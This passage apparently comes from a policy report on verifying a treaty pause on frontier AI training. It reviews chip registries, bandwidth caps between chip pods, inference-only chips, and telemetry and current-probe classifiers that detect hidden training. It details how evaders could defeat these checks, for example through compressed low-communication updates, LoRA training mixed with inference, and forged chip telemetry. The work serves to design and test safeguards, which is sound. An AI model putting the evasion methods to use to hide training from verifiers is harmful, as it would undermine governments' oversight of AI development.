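Cloud records don't cover chips that the developer owns, as in Rahman's simulation. A chip registry would cover them, and distributed training makes a registry more useful because an inefficient network needs more chips. But the registry would have to be nearly complete. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. A registry that missed 1 percent would omit 157,000, twice as many as the 10²⁶ FLOP network needs. To rule out the 10²⁴ FLOP run, it would have to miss fewer than 32. Future chips might prove their location by how quickly they respond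 to a trusted server, but most chips already in use can't do this.

Registration rules also depend on what counts as a cluster. The draft treaty already covers chips "networked to perform workloads together" at any distance, but an inspector who found one small site would struggle to prove that it belonged to a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore adds a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. Without it, a site could use slower chips to hold a much larger model while staying under the computing limit. MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of evasion, while Rahman's paper puts the increase at about 50 percent for a 10²⁵ FLOP run. The limit would not affect the cheapest way past the treaty's ceiling, which is to use two sites with 16 H100s each, because each site would be exactly at the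 limit.

For larger networks, Rahman relies more on people to expose the operation. Thousands of sites would need buyers, installers and technicians, any of whom might report it, and the purchases would leave financial records. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private evaders but weak against states, and surprise inspections as moderately effective against both. These ratings are based on judgment rather than measurement. Inspectors would have to visit many sites at once, since newer versions of DiLoCo can continue training after losing some sites.

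*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a broader objection from Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance. He calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would require controlling all such computing. His objection is strongest at the draft treaty's ceiling, where 32 chips in two ordinary buildings may be enough. At 10²⁶ FLOP, an evader would have to hide billions of dollars of hardware and the staff of several thousand sites.

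## Network limits and inference-only chips

Training over the internet is inefficient mainly because the links between sites are slow. A treaty could create the same limit inside a monitored data center by slowing the connections between groups of chips until they can carry users' text but not gradients. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US policy institute, introduced the idea in 2024 under the name Fixed Set, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. Manufacturers would sell chips in small sets, with fast links inside each set and no easy way to connect the sets. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds a more flexible version, with an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on the total bandwidth between them.

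Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to chips that operators already own. The operator would rewire its chips into pods, each connected to the rest of the network through a switch that can be set to either normal data-center speeds of about 400 gigabits per second or about one megabit per second. Inspectors and cameras would check the wiring and the position of each switch. Inspectors would also have to rule out hidden radio links, perhaps by enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The verifier would never need to see the operator's weights, code or data, because it only has to know how much data can leave each pod.

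### The gap between gradients and text

Sarbakysh and Moskvin illustrate the gap between training and inference bandwidth with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At 2 bytes each, its gradients take up 1.34 terabytes. If a training step takes 10 seconds, each group of chips that holds a copy of the model has to send about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bytes per second and receive the same amount. During inference, each chip processes at most about 10,000 tokens per second. At 2 bytes per token, a serving pod of 72 chips therefore needs about 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second, which is almost 100,000 times less.

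A cheater would try to close this gap by sending less data. Scher and Thiergart allowed for this when they calculated a cap for pods of 128 H100s. Ordinary training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would need about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. They assumed that a cheater could send updates a hundredth as often and make each one a hundredth the size, which would reduce the traffic to 13 megabytes per second. A pod that serves the same model needs about 85 kilobytes per second. They therefore suggested a cap of 125 kilobytes per second, which would make even the low-communication training run take about 100 times as long.

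The cheater could instead put different layers of a model in different pods and pass the intermediate results between them. If those results consist of 5,000 numbers per token at 2 bytes each, a limit of 125 KB/s allows only 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the results a hundredfold would raise this to 1,250, but Meta's training run processed about 2.6 million tokens per second.

A cap this low would also block honest work, since loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting the switch run at full speed occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. But at 400 gigabits per second, a pod could send out all of Llama's weights in 16 seconds, and a cheater might not need any more time than that. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer cites an experiment in which researchers trained parts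 of a model separately for about 10,000 H100-hours before merging them. A pod of 100 chips would take four days to do that much training, so an exchange every two days could be enough.

One of the fixes Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest is safer. The operator would first send the weights to a server that the verifier trusts, and the server would check them before passing them into the pod. Loading needs high speed only into the pod, so a switch could allow fast loading without ever letting a pod send weights out quickly.

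### A test on four chips

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a small working prototype. They used two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each, joined by a 100-gigabit link, and wrote a program that recorded the traffic between the machines.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin fine-tuned two small language models, one with 8 billion weights, across the machines. Traffic between the machines averaged 2 to 3 GB/s during fine-tuning and about 10 KB/s when they answered text requests. Image generation produced peaks of about 700 KB/s, while video generation produced less traffic because each clip took so long to compute. Sarbakysh and Moskvin set a limit of 1 MB/s, with a further alarm if the machines exchanged more than 2 GB in an hour.

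They then tried to get past the limit with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. But the updates still traveled in bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, which set off the alarm.

This run was easy to catch because nothing was done to hide its bursts. At 2 GB/s, the original 10 terabytes would take about 1.4 hours to send. The DiLoCo traffic would average about 20 MB/s if spread evenly over the same period, still 20 times the 1 MB/s limit. But compressing the updates 146-fold, as the Covenant-72B team did, could bring the average well below the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test this.

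The prototype also ran entirely in software on the operator's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable" because an operator could alter the readings. A physical limiter would be harder to defeat, and they report that the engineering firm Amodo has built one that controls each chip tray's traffic with a separate network processor.

The models tested were small enough to fit on one or two chips, whereas companies often spread a large model over dozens. In a real data center, each pod would have to be big enough to contain the traffic between those chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning or LoRA, which both need much less communication between machines than pretraining does, and they warn that the limit may not work against either.

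### Random routing between racks

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, published in August 2026, describes a more elaborate design that adds random routing to the cap as a second obstacle. Each pod is a single rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, enough to serve a model with 6 trillion weights, the size Lucid estimates for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Each rack can exchange at most 125 MB/s with the outside, and racks can't contact one another directly. A router sends each request to a random rack.

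Lucid, which develops verification technology, has not yet built the system but claims it would slow the training of a model ten times larger than Fable by a factor of at least 350. The figure comes from an analysis that the company generated with Anthropic's Claude, and nobody has tested it on hardware.

The reasoning starts from memory. Training a model with 60 trillion weights takes at least 480 terabytes, even at an economical 8 bytes per weight. One rack has 30.5 terabytes of fast memory, so the cheater has to spread the model's layers over at least 16 racks and pass intermediate results from each rack to the next. Because the router picks racks at random, a result reaches one with the right layers only about once in 16 tries. The slowdown follows from how much data this takes:

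- Slowdown = normal speed × crossings per token × bytes per crossing × tries per delivery ÷ cap

Without a cap, each rack would process 12,000 tokens per second. A chain of 16 racks has 15 boundaries, and every token crosses each one twice, once forward and once back. If each crossing transfers 8,192 bytes after fourfold compression, the slowdown is 12,000 × 30 × 8,192 × 16 ÷ 125,000,000, or about 380. A run that would normally occupy 440 racks for three months would take about four years on 10,000 racks.

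The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If the cap were ten times higher, the slowdown would be ten times smaller. If the operator could choose which racks share a router, it could put racks with the same layers behind the same router, and random routing would no longer matter. Lucid calculates that the slowdown could then fall to about 25, so it recommends that auditors assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. The same analysis gives a slowdown of 140 if two unproven training techniques work, and its summary claims only "at least 100".

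Honest operators would have to reorganize their services. An AI agent could no longer search the web or run code from inside a rack. Software outside the rack would carry out each action and send the result back as a new request, probably to a different rack. That rack would have to reprocess the whole conversation because it would not have the stored results from earlier turns. Lucid expects ordinary text services to adapt with modest changes, but expects the design to disrupt interactive research and custom software much more.

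### Why the proposed caps differ by a factor of 1,000

The proposed caps range from 100 KB/s to 125 MB/s. The last column of the table shows what each cap would mean for the example model with 100 billion weights. If a cheater compressed its updates as heavily as Covenant-72B's team did, each update would be about 2.7 gigabytes.

| Proposal | Unit to which the cap applies | Estimated or measured inference traffic | Cap in each direction | Time to send one update |
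|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer | Rack equal to about 100 H100s | 20 KB/s | 100 KB/s | 7.6 hours |
| Scher and Thiergart | Pod of 128 H100s | 85 KB/s | 125 KB/s | 6.1 hours |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Machine with two A100s | 10 to 700 KB/s | 1 MB/s | 46 minutes |
| Lucid | Rack of 72 GB200s | Up to 60 MB/s | 125 MB/s | 22 seconds |

Part of the difference comes from how much traffic each proposal assumes. Clymer divides Google's 480 trillion tokens a month evenly among all its AI chips, which he estimates at roughly 3 million H100-equivalents. Many of those chips presumably do work other than answering text requests, so a busy serving rack would need much more than the 20 KB/s average. The prototype's 1 MB/s limit would also be too low for a large rack, because Sarbakysh and Moskvin themselves estimate that a busy 72-chip pod serving DeepSeek-R1 needs 1.4 MB/s.

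Faster chips also need higher caps. Scher and Thiergart's pod of 128 H100s processes about 40,000 prompt tokens per second, while Lucid expects a rack of 72 GB200s to process up to 450,000. That alone raises the traffic more than tenfold, so a cap that worked for one generation of chips could throttle the next.

The number of bytes per token matters even more. A token's index number fits in about 2 bytes, but services usually send much more. OpenAI's streaming format, for example, adds identifiers, timestamps and punctuation to each token. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, rounds the total to 250 bytes per token and calculates that a pod of 256 chips generating 385,000 tokens per second would send 96 MB/s. At 2 bytes per token, the same output would take less than 1 MB/s. An operator could avoid most of this traffic by adding the extra data after the output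 leaves the pod.

Images are harder to shrink than text. Lucid estimates that text requests would need at most 6 MB/s per rack, but image-heavy requests could need 30 to 60 MB/s. It roughly doubles the upper figure to leave headroom. A treaty could set a low cap for pods that handle only text and monitor other pods more closely.

Whether a network limit can hinder training that needs little communication depends on how low the cap is. Suppose 20 pods of 128 H100s train the example model together on batches of 10 million tokens. A step takes about 4.7 seconds, so 500 steps take about 40 minutes. If the pods exchange updates every 500 steps and send each update while computing the next, a cap of 125 MB/s would not slow them at all, and a cap of 1 MB/s would slow them only slightly. At 100 KB/s, the run would take more than ten times as long.

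This example favors the cheater. Covenant-72B's team exchanged updates every 30 steps, and no one has shown that a large model would learn well with both 500 steps between exchanges and such heavy compression. The combined update that each pod receives may also be larger than the one it sends. Still, the example suggests that Lucid's cap would do little to hinder the training of a model small enough to fit in one rack. Random routing wouldn't help much either, because every rack needs the same combined update, and it hardly matters which rack receives a given piece first. Lucid excludes such models from its claim but says the router and cap would still prevent anyone from training them efficiently on many racks, which seems doubtful on these figures.

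### Training that stays within the limits

A network cap does not affect a training run that stays within one pod. At half their peak speed, 128 H100s perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, in about six months. One of Lucid's racks could do the same in about 40 days at the training speed Lucid assumes.

Cankaya notes that Google can connect more than 9,000 of its chips in one pod, so a complete frontier training run could take place without any data leaving the pod. A network limit would have to apply inside such a pod, where the links are much faster and harder to monitor.

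Memory limits the size of the model that one pod can train, but each generation of racks has more of it. At 16 bytes per weight, the 13.5 terabytes of high-speed memory in Lucid's rack could hold a model of about 840 billion weights during training, not counting intermediate results. The Helios rack described in AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) also has 72 chips, but its 31 terabytes could hold about 1.9 trillion weights. A treaty that defined pods only by the number of chips would therefore become weaker as operators replaced their equipment.

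Smaller pods would be safer, since a pod of 16 H100s would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But the largest models would no longer fit, and others would run less efficiently. Scher and Thiergart note that Llama 3.1 405B doesn't fit on eight H100s at ordinary precision, and that serving becomes more efficient with larger pods, perhaps up to around 128 chips.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem, because most of the data it sends between machines can be text. Clymer imagines a developer that generates rollouts with the 95 percent of its computing that is under inspection, and calculates the updates with the other 5 percent, hidden in secret data centers. Having so little computing for the updates may not slow training much. Clymer cites research suggesting that a model learns about as quickly from only the most informative 5 percent of its rollouts as from all of them.

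The difficult part for this developer is getting new weights back into the pods. A full set for the example model is 200 gigabytes, which would take 2.3 days to load at 1 MB/s or 27 minutes at Lucid's 125 MB/s. If the developer trained only a LoRA with 0.32 percent as many numbers as the model, as in the example above, the file would be only 640 megabytes and would load in 11 minutes at 1 MB/s. Generating a batch of rollouts can take 15 to 20 minutes, so the cap would cause little delay. At 100 KB/s, loading the LoRA would take 1.8 hours. Clymer argues that reinforcement learning can tolerate delays of a few hours. If he is right, even the strictest cap in the table would be insufficient.

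He proposes combining the cap with regular memory wipes. If a verifier cleared each rack's memory every few minutes and let only approved weights reload at full speed, an unapproved 3-gigabyte model loading at 100 KB/s would never finish before the next wipe. The wipes would have to be frequent, because training the example LoRA with matrices one number wide instead of 16 would shrink it to 40 megabytes, which would load in under seven minutes. It is unclear how much such a small LoRA could learn.

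Another approach is to check whether the text leaving a pod came from the approved model, which means inspecting the content of the traffic as well as its volume. Clymer first said it was an open question whether such measures could be ready quickly. He later added that they probably could be, and that he expected prototypes of some within months.

### Chips built for inference

A verifier would need fewer network controls if the chips could not be used for training. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the technologies that governments should start developing early. Chipmakers already sell processors for inference, but design them to do that work faster or more cheaply, not to prevent training.

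Much of the demand for inference chips comes from services that must respond immediately, such as voice assistants. SemiAnalysis gives the example of a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which can read 64 terabytes from memory per second. Running GLM-5 for one user requires reading about 21 gigabytes per token, so the server could in theory generate about 3,000 tokens per second. It actually generates far fewer, because the chips lose time starting and synchronizing many small programs. A chip designed to reduce these delays can respond faster, and its designers may leave out features that training would use.

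A chip's suitability for training depends mostly on its memory, the number formats it handles best, and its links to other chips. Chips with very little memory are poorly suited to training, which needs about eight times as much memory per weight as inference does. Slow memory hinders training less than it hinders text generation. Chips that work best with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers are less suitable for ordinary 16-bit training, but developers can adapt, as DeepSeek did when it trained its V3 model partly in 8-bit arithmetic. Slow links make it harder to combine many chips, though an operator can often add network cards.

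The table applies these criteria to six chips that companies announced or sold for inference in 2025 and 2026. The judgments are based on the announced designs, not on measurements of how slowly each chip trains.

| Chip | What makes training slow | Physical or removable? | Can it generate or grade rollouts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq LPU | Only 230 megabytes of memory per chip | Physical, but an operator can combine many chips | Yes |
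| Nvidia Rubin CPX | No NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between chips; designed mainly for 4-bit arithmetic | The missing link is physical, but other networks can partly replace it | Better at reading and grading than at generating |
| Google Ironwood | Very little | Nothing to remove | Yes |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Designed mainly for 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic | Physical, but 8-bit training can work around it | Yes |
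| Qualcomm AI200 | Relatively slow memory and links | The memory is physical; an operator can add network capacity | Yes |
| Taalas HC1 | One model's weights are part of the circuit | Physical | Yes, with the built-in model and a LoRA |

The label "inference chip" can be misleading. Google introduced Ironwood in 2025 as a chip for inference, but up to 9,216 of them can work together in one pod, and Google also offers them for training. When Microsoft announced Maia 200 in January 2026, it said its own researchers would use the chip for synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A treaty that exempted chips marketed for inference would exempt both.

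The Groq LPU has a much stronger physical limit because it keeps weights in a small, very fast memory on the chip that can't be expanded. At 1 byte per weight, serving the example model would take about 435 chips. Training it at 16 bytes per weight would take about 7,000 just to hold the weights, gradients and optimizer data. This makes training expensive but doesn't rule it out, since an operator with enough chips could still try, and a smaller model would need fewer.

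The HC1, a chip announced in February 2026 by the Canadian startup Taalas, has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built into the silicon. Software can't change them, so the chip can't be used for pretraining. But it also has some ordinary memory and can run a LoRA alongside the fixed weights. A developer could therefore use it in reinforcement learning by training a LoRA on other chips, loading it onto the HC1 to generate rollouts, and repeating the process.

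A developer could fill its declared data centers with any of these chips, use them for rollouts or grading, and keep a few general-purpose chips for the updates, as in Clymer's scenario. Inference-only hardware would also not restrict the millions of general-purpose chips already in use, unless a treaty required operators to replace them.

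## Recognizing training from the signals of a single chip

A network limit has no effect on a run that stays inside one pod, and a site's power meter can miss a run that makes up a small part of the load. Measurements on individual chips could help detect both kinds of run. The verifier would feed these measurements to a workload classifier, a statistical model that infers what kind of computing a chip is doing. Cloud providers would need such a classifier too, because Seferis and Fist's plan for catching divided runs depends on each provider classifying its own jobs.

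Two recent studies built classifiers and then tried to fool them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used telemetry, the readings a chip reports about itself. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe, a coil that a verifier can clamp around a chip's power cable.

### Building and testing a classifier

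Researchers start with recordings of jobs whose type they already know. Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop's graphics chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training (421 disguised), 352 inference, and 185 other work such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they logged nine readings from each chip: how busy its processors and memory were, how much memory was in use, its power draw and temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going to and from the host computer.

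They then cut each recording into short windows and summarized each window as 166 numbers, called features. Some features describe levels, such as average power. Others describe change over time, such as how much the power varied, whether memory use was climbing, or whether the power draw was similar to what it had been five seconds earlier, which would suggest a repeating cycle.

The features go into a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the power varied by more than a certain amount, then votes for one kind of work. Software builds each tree from a different random sample of the windows, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. The share of trees that vote for training is the score, and the verifier decides how high it must be to raise an alarm.

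Both studies use two forests in sequence. The first separates AI work from everything else, and the second separates training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari leave absolute levels out of the second forest because it might otherwise memorize how many watts a particular chip draws during training, which would not help on other hardware.

Two windows from the same job look almost alike, so if one helped to build the classifier, recognizing the other would be weak evidence that it works on new jobs. Rahman and Tajdari therefore used all the windows from each job either to build the classifier or to test it. With 30-second windows, the classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It caught 98.9 percent of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others.

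The classifier could also work on chip models that it had never encountered. When it was built from eight models and tested on the ninth, it was at least 99.4 percent accurate every time. But a classifier built from a single consumer graphics chip often scored below 50 percent on data-center chips, so a verifier would need recordings from varied hardware.

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings from one H200 chip. These covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even though its training data included no recordings of the language models in the test. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55 percent of the time.

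### Why training leaves a trace

Measuring how hard a chip is working is not enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training setups on an H100 and compared how much arithmetic each did per byte fetched from memory. About 35 percent fell within the range for training. Processing a long prompt came closest to training, which makes sense because it is the same forward pass that begins a training step.

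The rest of the training step is more distinctive, because the backward pass needs extra memory and arithmetic. In the optimizer update, the chip fetches the gradient and running averages for every trained weight, does a few operations and writes the results back. Its arithmetic units are mostly idle while data moves to and from memory, so the chip briefly draws less current.

Gargiulo and Kulp found that this dip was the most recognizable part of training. The update is quieter than the passes around it, and more of its signal lies at low frequencies. Nearly all the useful signal is below 20,000 cycles per second, and the phases of a training step differ most below 200. A much slower sensor therefore works almost as well. Cutting the sampling rate from about 10 million readings a second to 38,000 only lowered accuracy from 96.6 to 94.6 percent.

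One telemetry reading a second is too coarse to show individual updates. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) ran test programs on more than 70 Nvidia chips, checked some of them against an external meter, and found that the built-in power sensor on the A100 and H100 measures power during only 25 percent of the running time. The sensor error was also about 5 percent, rather than the 5 watts that Nvidia's documentation claimed. A telemetry classifier therefore has to rely on slower signs, such as how memory fills at the start of a job and how power and memory use change together.

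### How well disguises work

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented 20 families of disguise, rebuilding the classifier each round with examples of the new ones. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time.

A verifier is unlikely to have examples of every disguise that a government might invent, so the more useful test leaves one family of disguises at a time out of the classifier's training data and measures how well the classifier detects it. Detection averaged 95.2 percent across the 18 families that used no inside knowledge. Including the other two, which were "white-box" disguises designed by someone who knew how the previous classifier worked, lowers the average to 92.2 percent. The 98.2 percent figure covers the whole collection, so it overstates how well the classifier would detect new disguises.

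The table shows the five families with detection below 90 percent and, for comparison, the four that spread training over several chips.

| Disguise | Detection with no examples of any disguise | Detection with examples of other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA mixed with inference, white-box | Not tested | 42.6% |
| Keeping the chip lightly used | 11% | 59.1% |
| Automatic control of how busy the chip is | 0% | 80.4% |
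| Training mixed with inference | 52 to 60% | 87.3% |
| Full fine-tuning mixed with inference, white-box | Not tested | 87.4% |
| Four disguises for training on several chips | 72 to 100% | 99.6 to 100% |

The multi-chip results are encouraging because a frontier run needs thousands of chips. These chips have to exchange gradients, and the exchange affects each chip's readings. But the largest machine in the study had eight chips, and nobody has shown that the same signs would be as clear across hundreds of servers.

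Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, each time building the classifier without examples of the disguise under test. They also measured how much each disguise slowed training. The slowdown varied among the four language models on which they measured it.

| Disguise | Detection when new to the classifier | Loss of training speed | How many times as long a run would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimizer update | At least 99% | 28 to 56% | 1.4 to 2.3 |
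| Throttling | At least 99% | 39 to 42% | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| Training mixed with inference | At least 99% | 48 to 56% | 1.9 to 2.3 |
| LoRA mixed with inference | 48 to 88% | 34 to 69% | 1.5 to 3.3 |

LoRA was the hardest to detect in both studies. It trains so few parameters that its optimizer update is very short, only about 1 percent of each window in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings. The features describe the whole window, so the update hardly changes them.

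Gargiulo and Kulp repaired this with an extra rule that looks for the dip directly. It measures how far the current falls at its lowest point:

- Dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median level)

If the current's level is usually 100 and falls to 32 during the update, the depth is 0.68, which was the typical value for disguised LoRA. The rule changes a verdict from inference to training if the depth exceeds a threshold, set between about 0.3 and 0.5, and more than half of the signal in the dip is below 10,000 cycles per second. The second condition excludes moments when the chip is idle, since an idle chip produces mostly high-frequency noise.

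With this rule, detection of disguised LoRA rose to at least 98 percent, but false alarms also rose by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points on recordings not used to set the threshold. The rule addresses a weakness that Gargiulo and Kulp had already found, so its success is little evidence of how well it would work against an operator who knew about it and tried to hide the dip.

The slowdowns may also overstate how much a cheater would lose. In two of the four disguises, much of the lost speed comes from inference that runs only as cover. A company with millions of customers could use the inference it runs for them as cover instead. Its training would still be slow, but that inference would earn money.

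LoRA is also less useful to a cheater who wants a new frontier model, because it adapts a model that already exists. A treaty aimed only at pretraining could therefore tolerate missing some LoRA training. Missing it would matter more for reinforcement learning, where an operator might train a LoRA on a few hidden chips and generate the rollouts on declared ones.

### Who controls the sensor

Telemetry is by far the easier signal to collect. The chip's ordinary software provides the readings, and logging them doesn't slow the work. Nine readings a second take up well under 100 bytes, so 100,000 chips would produce less than 10 megabytes per second.

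A chip's operator can change the signals it reports. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that whoever administers the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters, and that even the H100 has no tamper-proof log. Nvidia offers a protected mode called Confidential Computing, but researchers have broken it at low cost.

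Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this limitation. Their results hold against a chip's owner only if the hardware protects the readings, signs them before they leave the chip, and proves that nobody has replaced the monitoring software, since an owner who could forge readings would not need to disguise the workload. One of the classifier's developers has since turned to physical sensors for this reason, in a Manifund funding proposal titled *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*.

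Telemetry is more trustworthy when a cloud provider uses it to monitor a customer, because the provider controls the host computer and the customer controls only the programs that run on it. Seferis and Fist had this setting in mind, and a provider could use the classifier in it without waiting for new chips. But governments that make a treaty with each other can't assume that the provider is honest.

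Monfared and colleagues suggest a way to test whether an untrusted chip is busy. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle that takes a known amount of computing and times the answer. A late answer suggests that the chip was doing other work. The method uses extra power and doesn't show whether that work was training, but it could show that a chip the operator had declared idle was in use.

A current probe belongs to the verifier, so the operator can't alter its readings with software. The operator can still change the current itself by choosing what the chip runs. The verifier also needs physical access to every chip and has to make sure nobody tampers with the probe or supplies power by another route. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the probe covered the chip's power cable but missed the current drawn through the motherboard slot, which can supply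 up to 75 watts to such cards.

Installing and guarding a probe for each of 100,000 chips would probably cost more than processing the probes' data. At 2 bytes per sample, recording 10 million samples a second from every chip would produce 2 terabytes per second. Recording 38,000 samples a second would reduce the total to 7.6 gigabytes per second, and a small computer beside each rack could extract the features and discard the rest.

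Probes may also reveal more than an operator wants to share. Telemetry contains no weights, data or program code, but Rahman and Tajdari cite an experiment in which researchers worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. An operator could reasonably ask that the raw recordings never leave the building.

Comparing the power a computer draws at the wall with the power its chip reports would make some disguises harder. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 jobs on a desktop computer with a power meter at the wall socket, then subtracted the chip's reported power from the meter reading. Ordinary AI jobs left 68 to 80 watts for the rest of the computer, while four of the disguises left 180 to 230 watts because they kept the main processor busy with work that didn't appear in the chip's telemetry.

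### A 3 percent error rate across 100,000 chips

An error rate that looks small in a study can produce more false alarms than inspectors can handle. Suppose 100,000 chips are all doing permitted inference, and a verifier checks each of them once with Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. At a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent, it would flag about 3,060 chips, all of them wrongly.

Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 chips are secretly training. The classifier would flag about 99 of them, along with 3,057 chips that were not training, so only about one flagged chip in 32 would be training. In the study, 97 percent of flagged windows came from training, because more than half of all the windows did. Chips used for secret training would be a much smaller share of a real data center.

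Checking once would not be enough, because an operator could train at other times. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so continuous monitoring of 100,000 honest chips would produce about 8.8 million false alarms a day. A verifier could require a higher score before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more disguised training.

The rate could also be quite different in practice, because Rahman and Tajdari measured it on their own mix of jobs, which did not include a busy service answering many users at once. If a treaty permits some fine-tuning, the classifier would also raise alarms for training that is real but legal, and it can't determine the size of a run from one chip.

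### Combining readings over time and across chips

A verifier could reduce these errors by waiting for several alarms before acting. If errors were independent, requiring three alarms in five readings would cut the number of flagged chips from 3,060 to about 27. Taking more readings would also expose white-box LoRA, the hardest disguise to detect. In 100 readings, which take 50 minutes, a chip doing only permitted work would trigger about three alarms, and a chip running white-box LoRA would trigger about 43. A verifier who acted only after 20 alarms would almost never be wrong.

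But many of the errors are systematic. A program that the classifier mislabels as training will probably get the same label an hour later. Rahman and Tajdari's results are weak evidence for this. Accuracy stayed between 98.2 and 99.0 percent whether the windows lasted 15 seconds or two minutes, so watching up to eight times as long removed less than half of the errors.

Kimpson found much clearer examples. He rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published recordings, one with examples of disguises and one without, and tested both on new recordings from the same model of chip.

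| Work on the new recordings | Flagged by the version without disguises | Flagged by the version with disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 100% | 100% |
| Generating text | 0% | 0% |
| Reading prompts | 2.4% | 100% |
| Training and inference sharing the chip freely | 0% | 100% |

The version with examples of disguises flagged every window of prompt reading as training. Some AI services use separate chips for reading prompts, and those chips would be flagged all day. If they made up a tenth of the 100,000 chips, the verifier would have 10,000 to investigate, however long it monitored them. The other version rarely made this mistake, but it missed every window of one hidden training run, so longer monitoring would not have caught that run. Longer monitoring would also have missed some disguised runs in the site-power simulation by Kimpson and colleagues.

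Gargiulo and Kulp did not test their classifier on text generation, because their inference recordings contain only prompt reading. They made inference as similar to training as possible, which makes the test demanding but leaves out much of what a chatbot's chips do. The results of Kimpson's repeat test also warrant some caution, because he used a different sampling rate and no filter for high frequencies, and his rebuilt classifier was right only 91 percent of the time on the original recordings.

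Fitting the classifier to recordings from the chip it will monitor works better. Kimpson did this, then hid 188 episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, among periods of inference. The classifier examined overlapping five-second windows and raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. It caught all 188 episodes. A detector that he fitted only to recordings of declared work, with no examples of training, also caught them all.

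False alarms remained a problem for the classifier. It raised three in 28.5 minutes of ordinary text generation, or 6.3 an hour, and was in alarm 1 percent of the time. At that rate, about 1,000 of 100,000 chips would be in alarm at any moment. Kimpson measured an error rate of at most 1.5 percent per window. With a new window every second, independent errors at that rate would trigger the three-in-five rule about once every 14 hours. But overlapping windows share most of their data, so one odd moment can set off several of them. Half an hour is too short to estimate the false alarm rate precisely, and the classifier raised no alarms in more than eight hours on an idle chip.

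A verifier could also combine readings from many chips, since a large training run has to occupy many of them for a long time. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's ceiling, takes about 23,000 chip-days on H100s. The verifier could ignore brief alarms and investigate only when flagged chips had accumulated that much time. Persistent errors would defeat this simple method, because 3,060 chips doing permitted work but wrongly flagged all the time would reach the total in less than eight days.

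The verifier therefore needs to know which flagged chips are working together. Copies of a model that synchronize their gradients also update their weights at nearly the same moment, while separate inference servers don't need to synchronize. A verifier with a current probe on each chip could look for dips in current that occur on thousands of chips at once. This seems the most promising use of the probes, but Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only one chip, and Kimpson did not test several at once. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo would also weaken the pattern, because sites using them seldom synchronize.

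Averaging over chips helps less when they all run the same program. A company may serve one model from 5,000 chips, and if the classifier mislabels that program, it may do so on all 5,000. A second sensor has a similar limit. Two independent checks with error rates of 3.06 percent would both wrongly flag only about 94 of the 100,000 chips. But telemetry and a current probe could both confuse prompt reading with training for the same physical reason, so their errors may not be independent.

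### Whether detection has the advantage

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders are "structurally favored". They reason in part that training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, and therefore about three times as much energy, and that no disguise can remove the extra work. This is true for a given number of tokens, but neither telemetry nor a current probe counts tokens. A chip running inference on three times as many tokens uses about as much energy as one that is training.

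The operator also controls how much energy each operation uses, as Kimpson and colleagues showed on the A100. Energy may be a useful feature for a classifier, but it gives the verifier a weaker guarantee than Rahman and Tajdari suggest.

The results for training on several chips support their case better. Synchronizing chips creates patterns that are hard to hide, and a large run gives the verifier weeks to find them. The most effective disguises were for small amounts of training on one chip.

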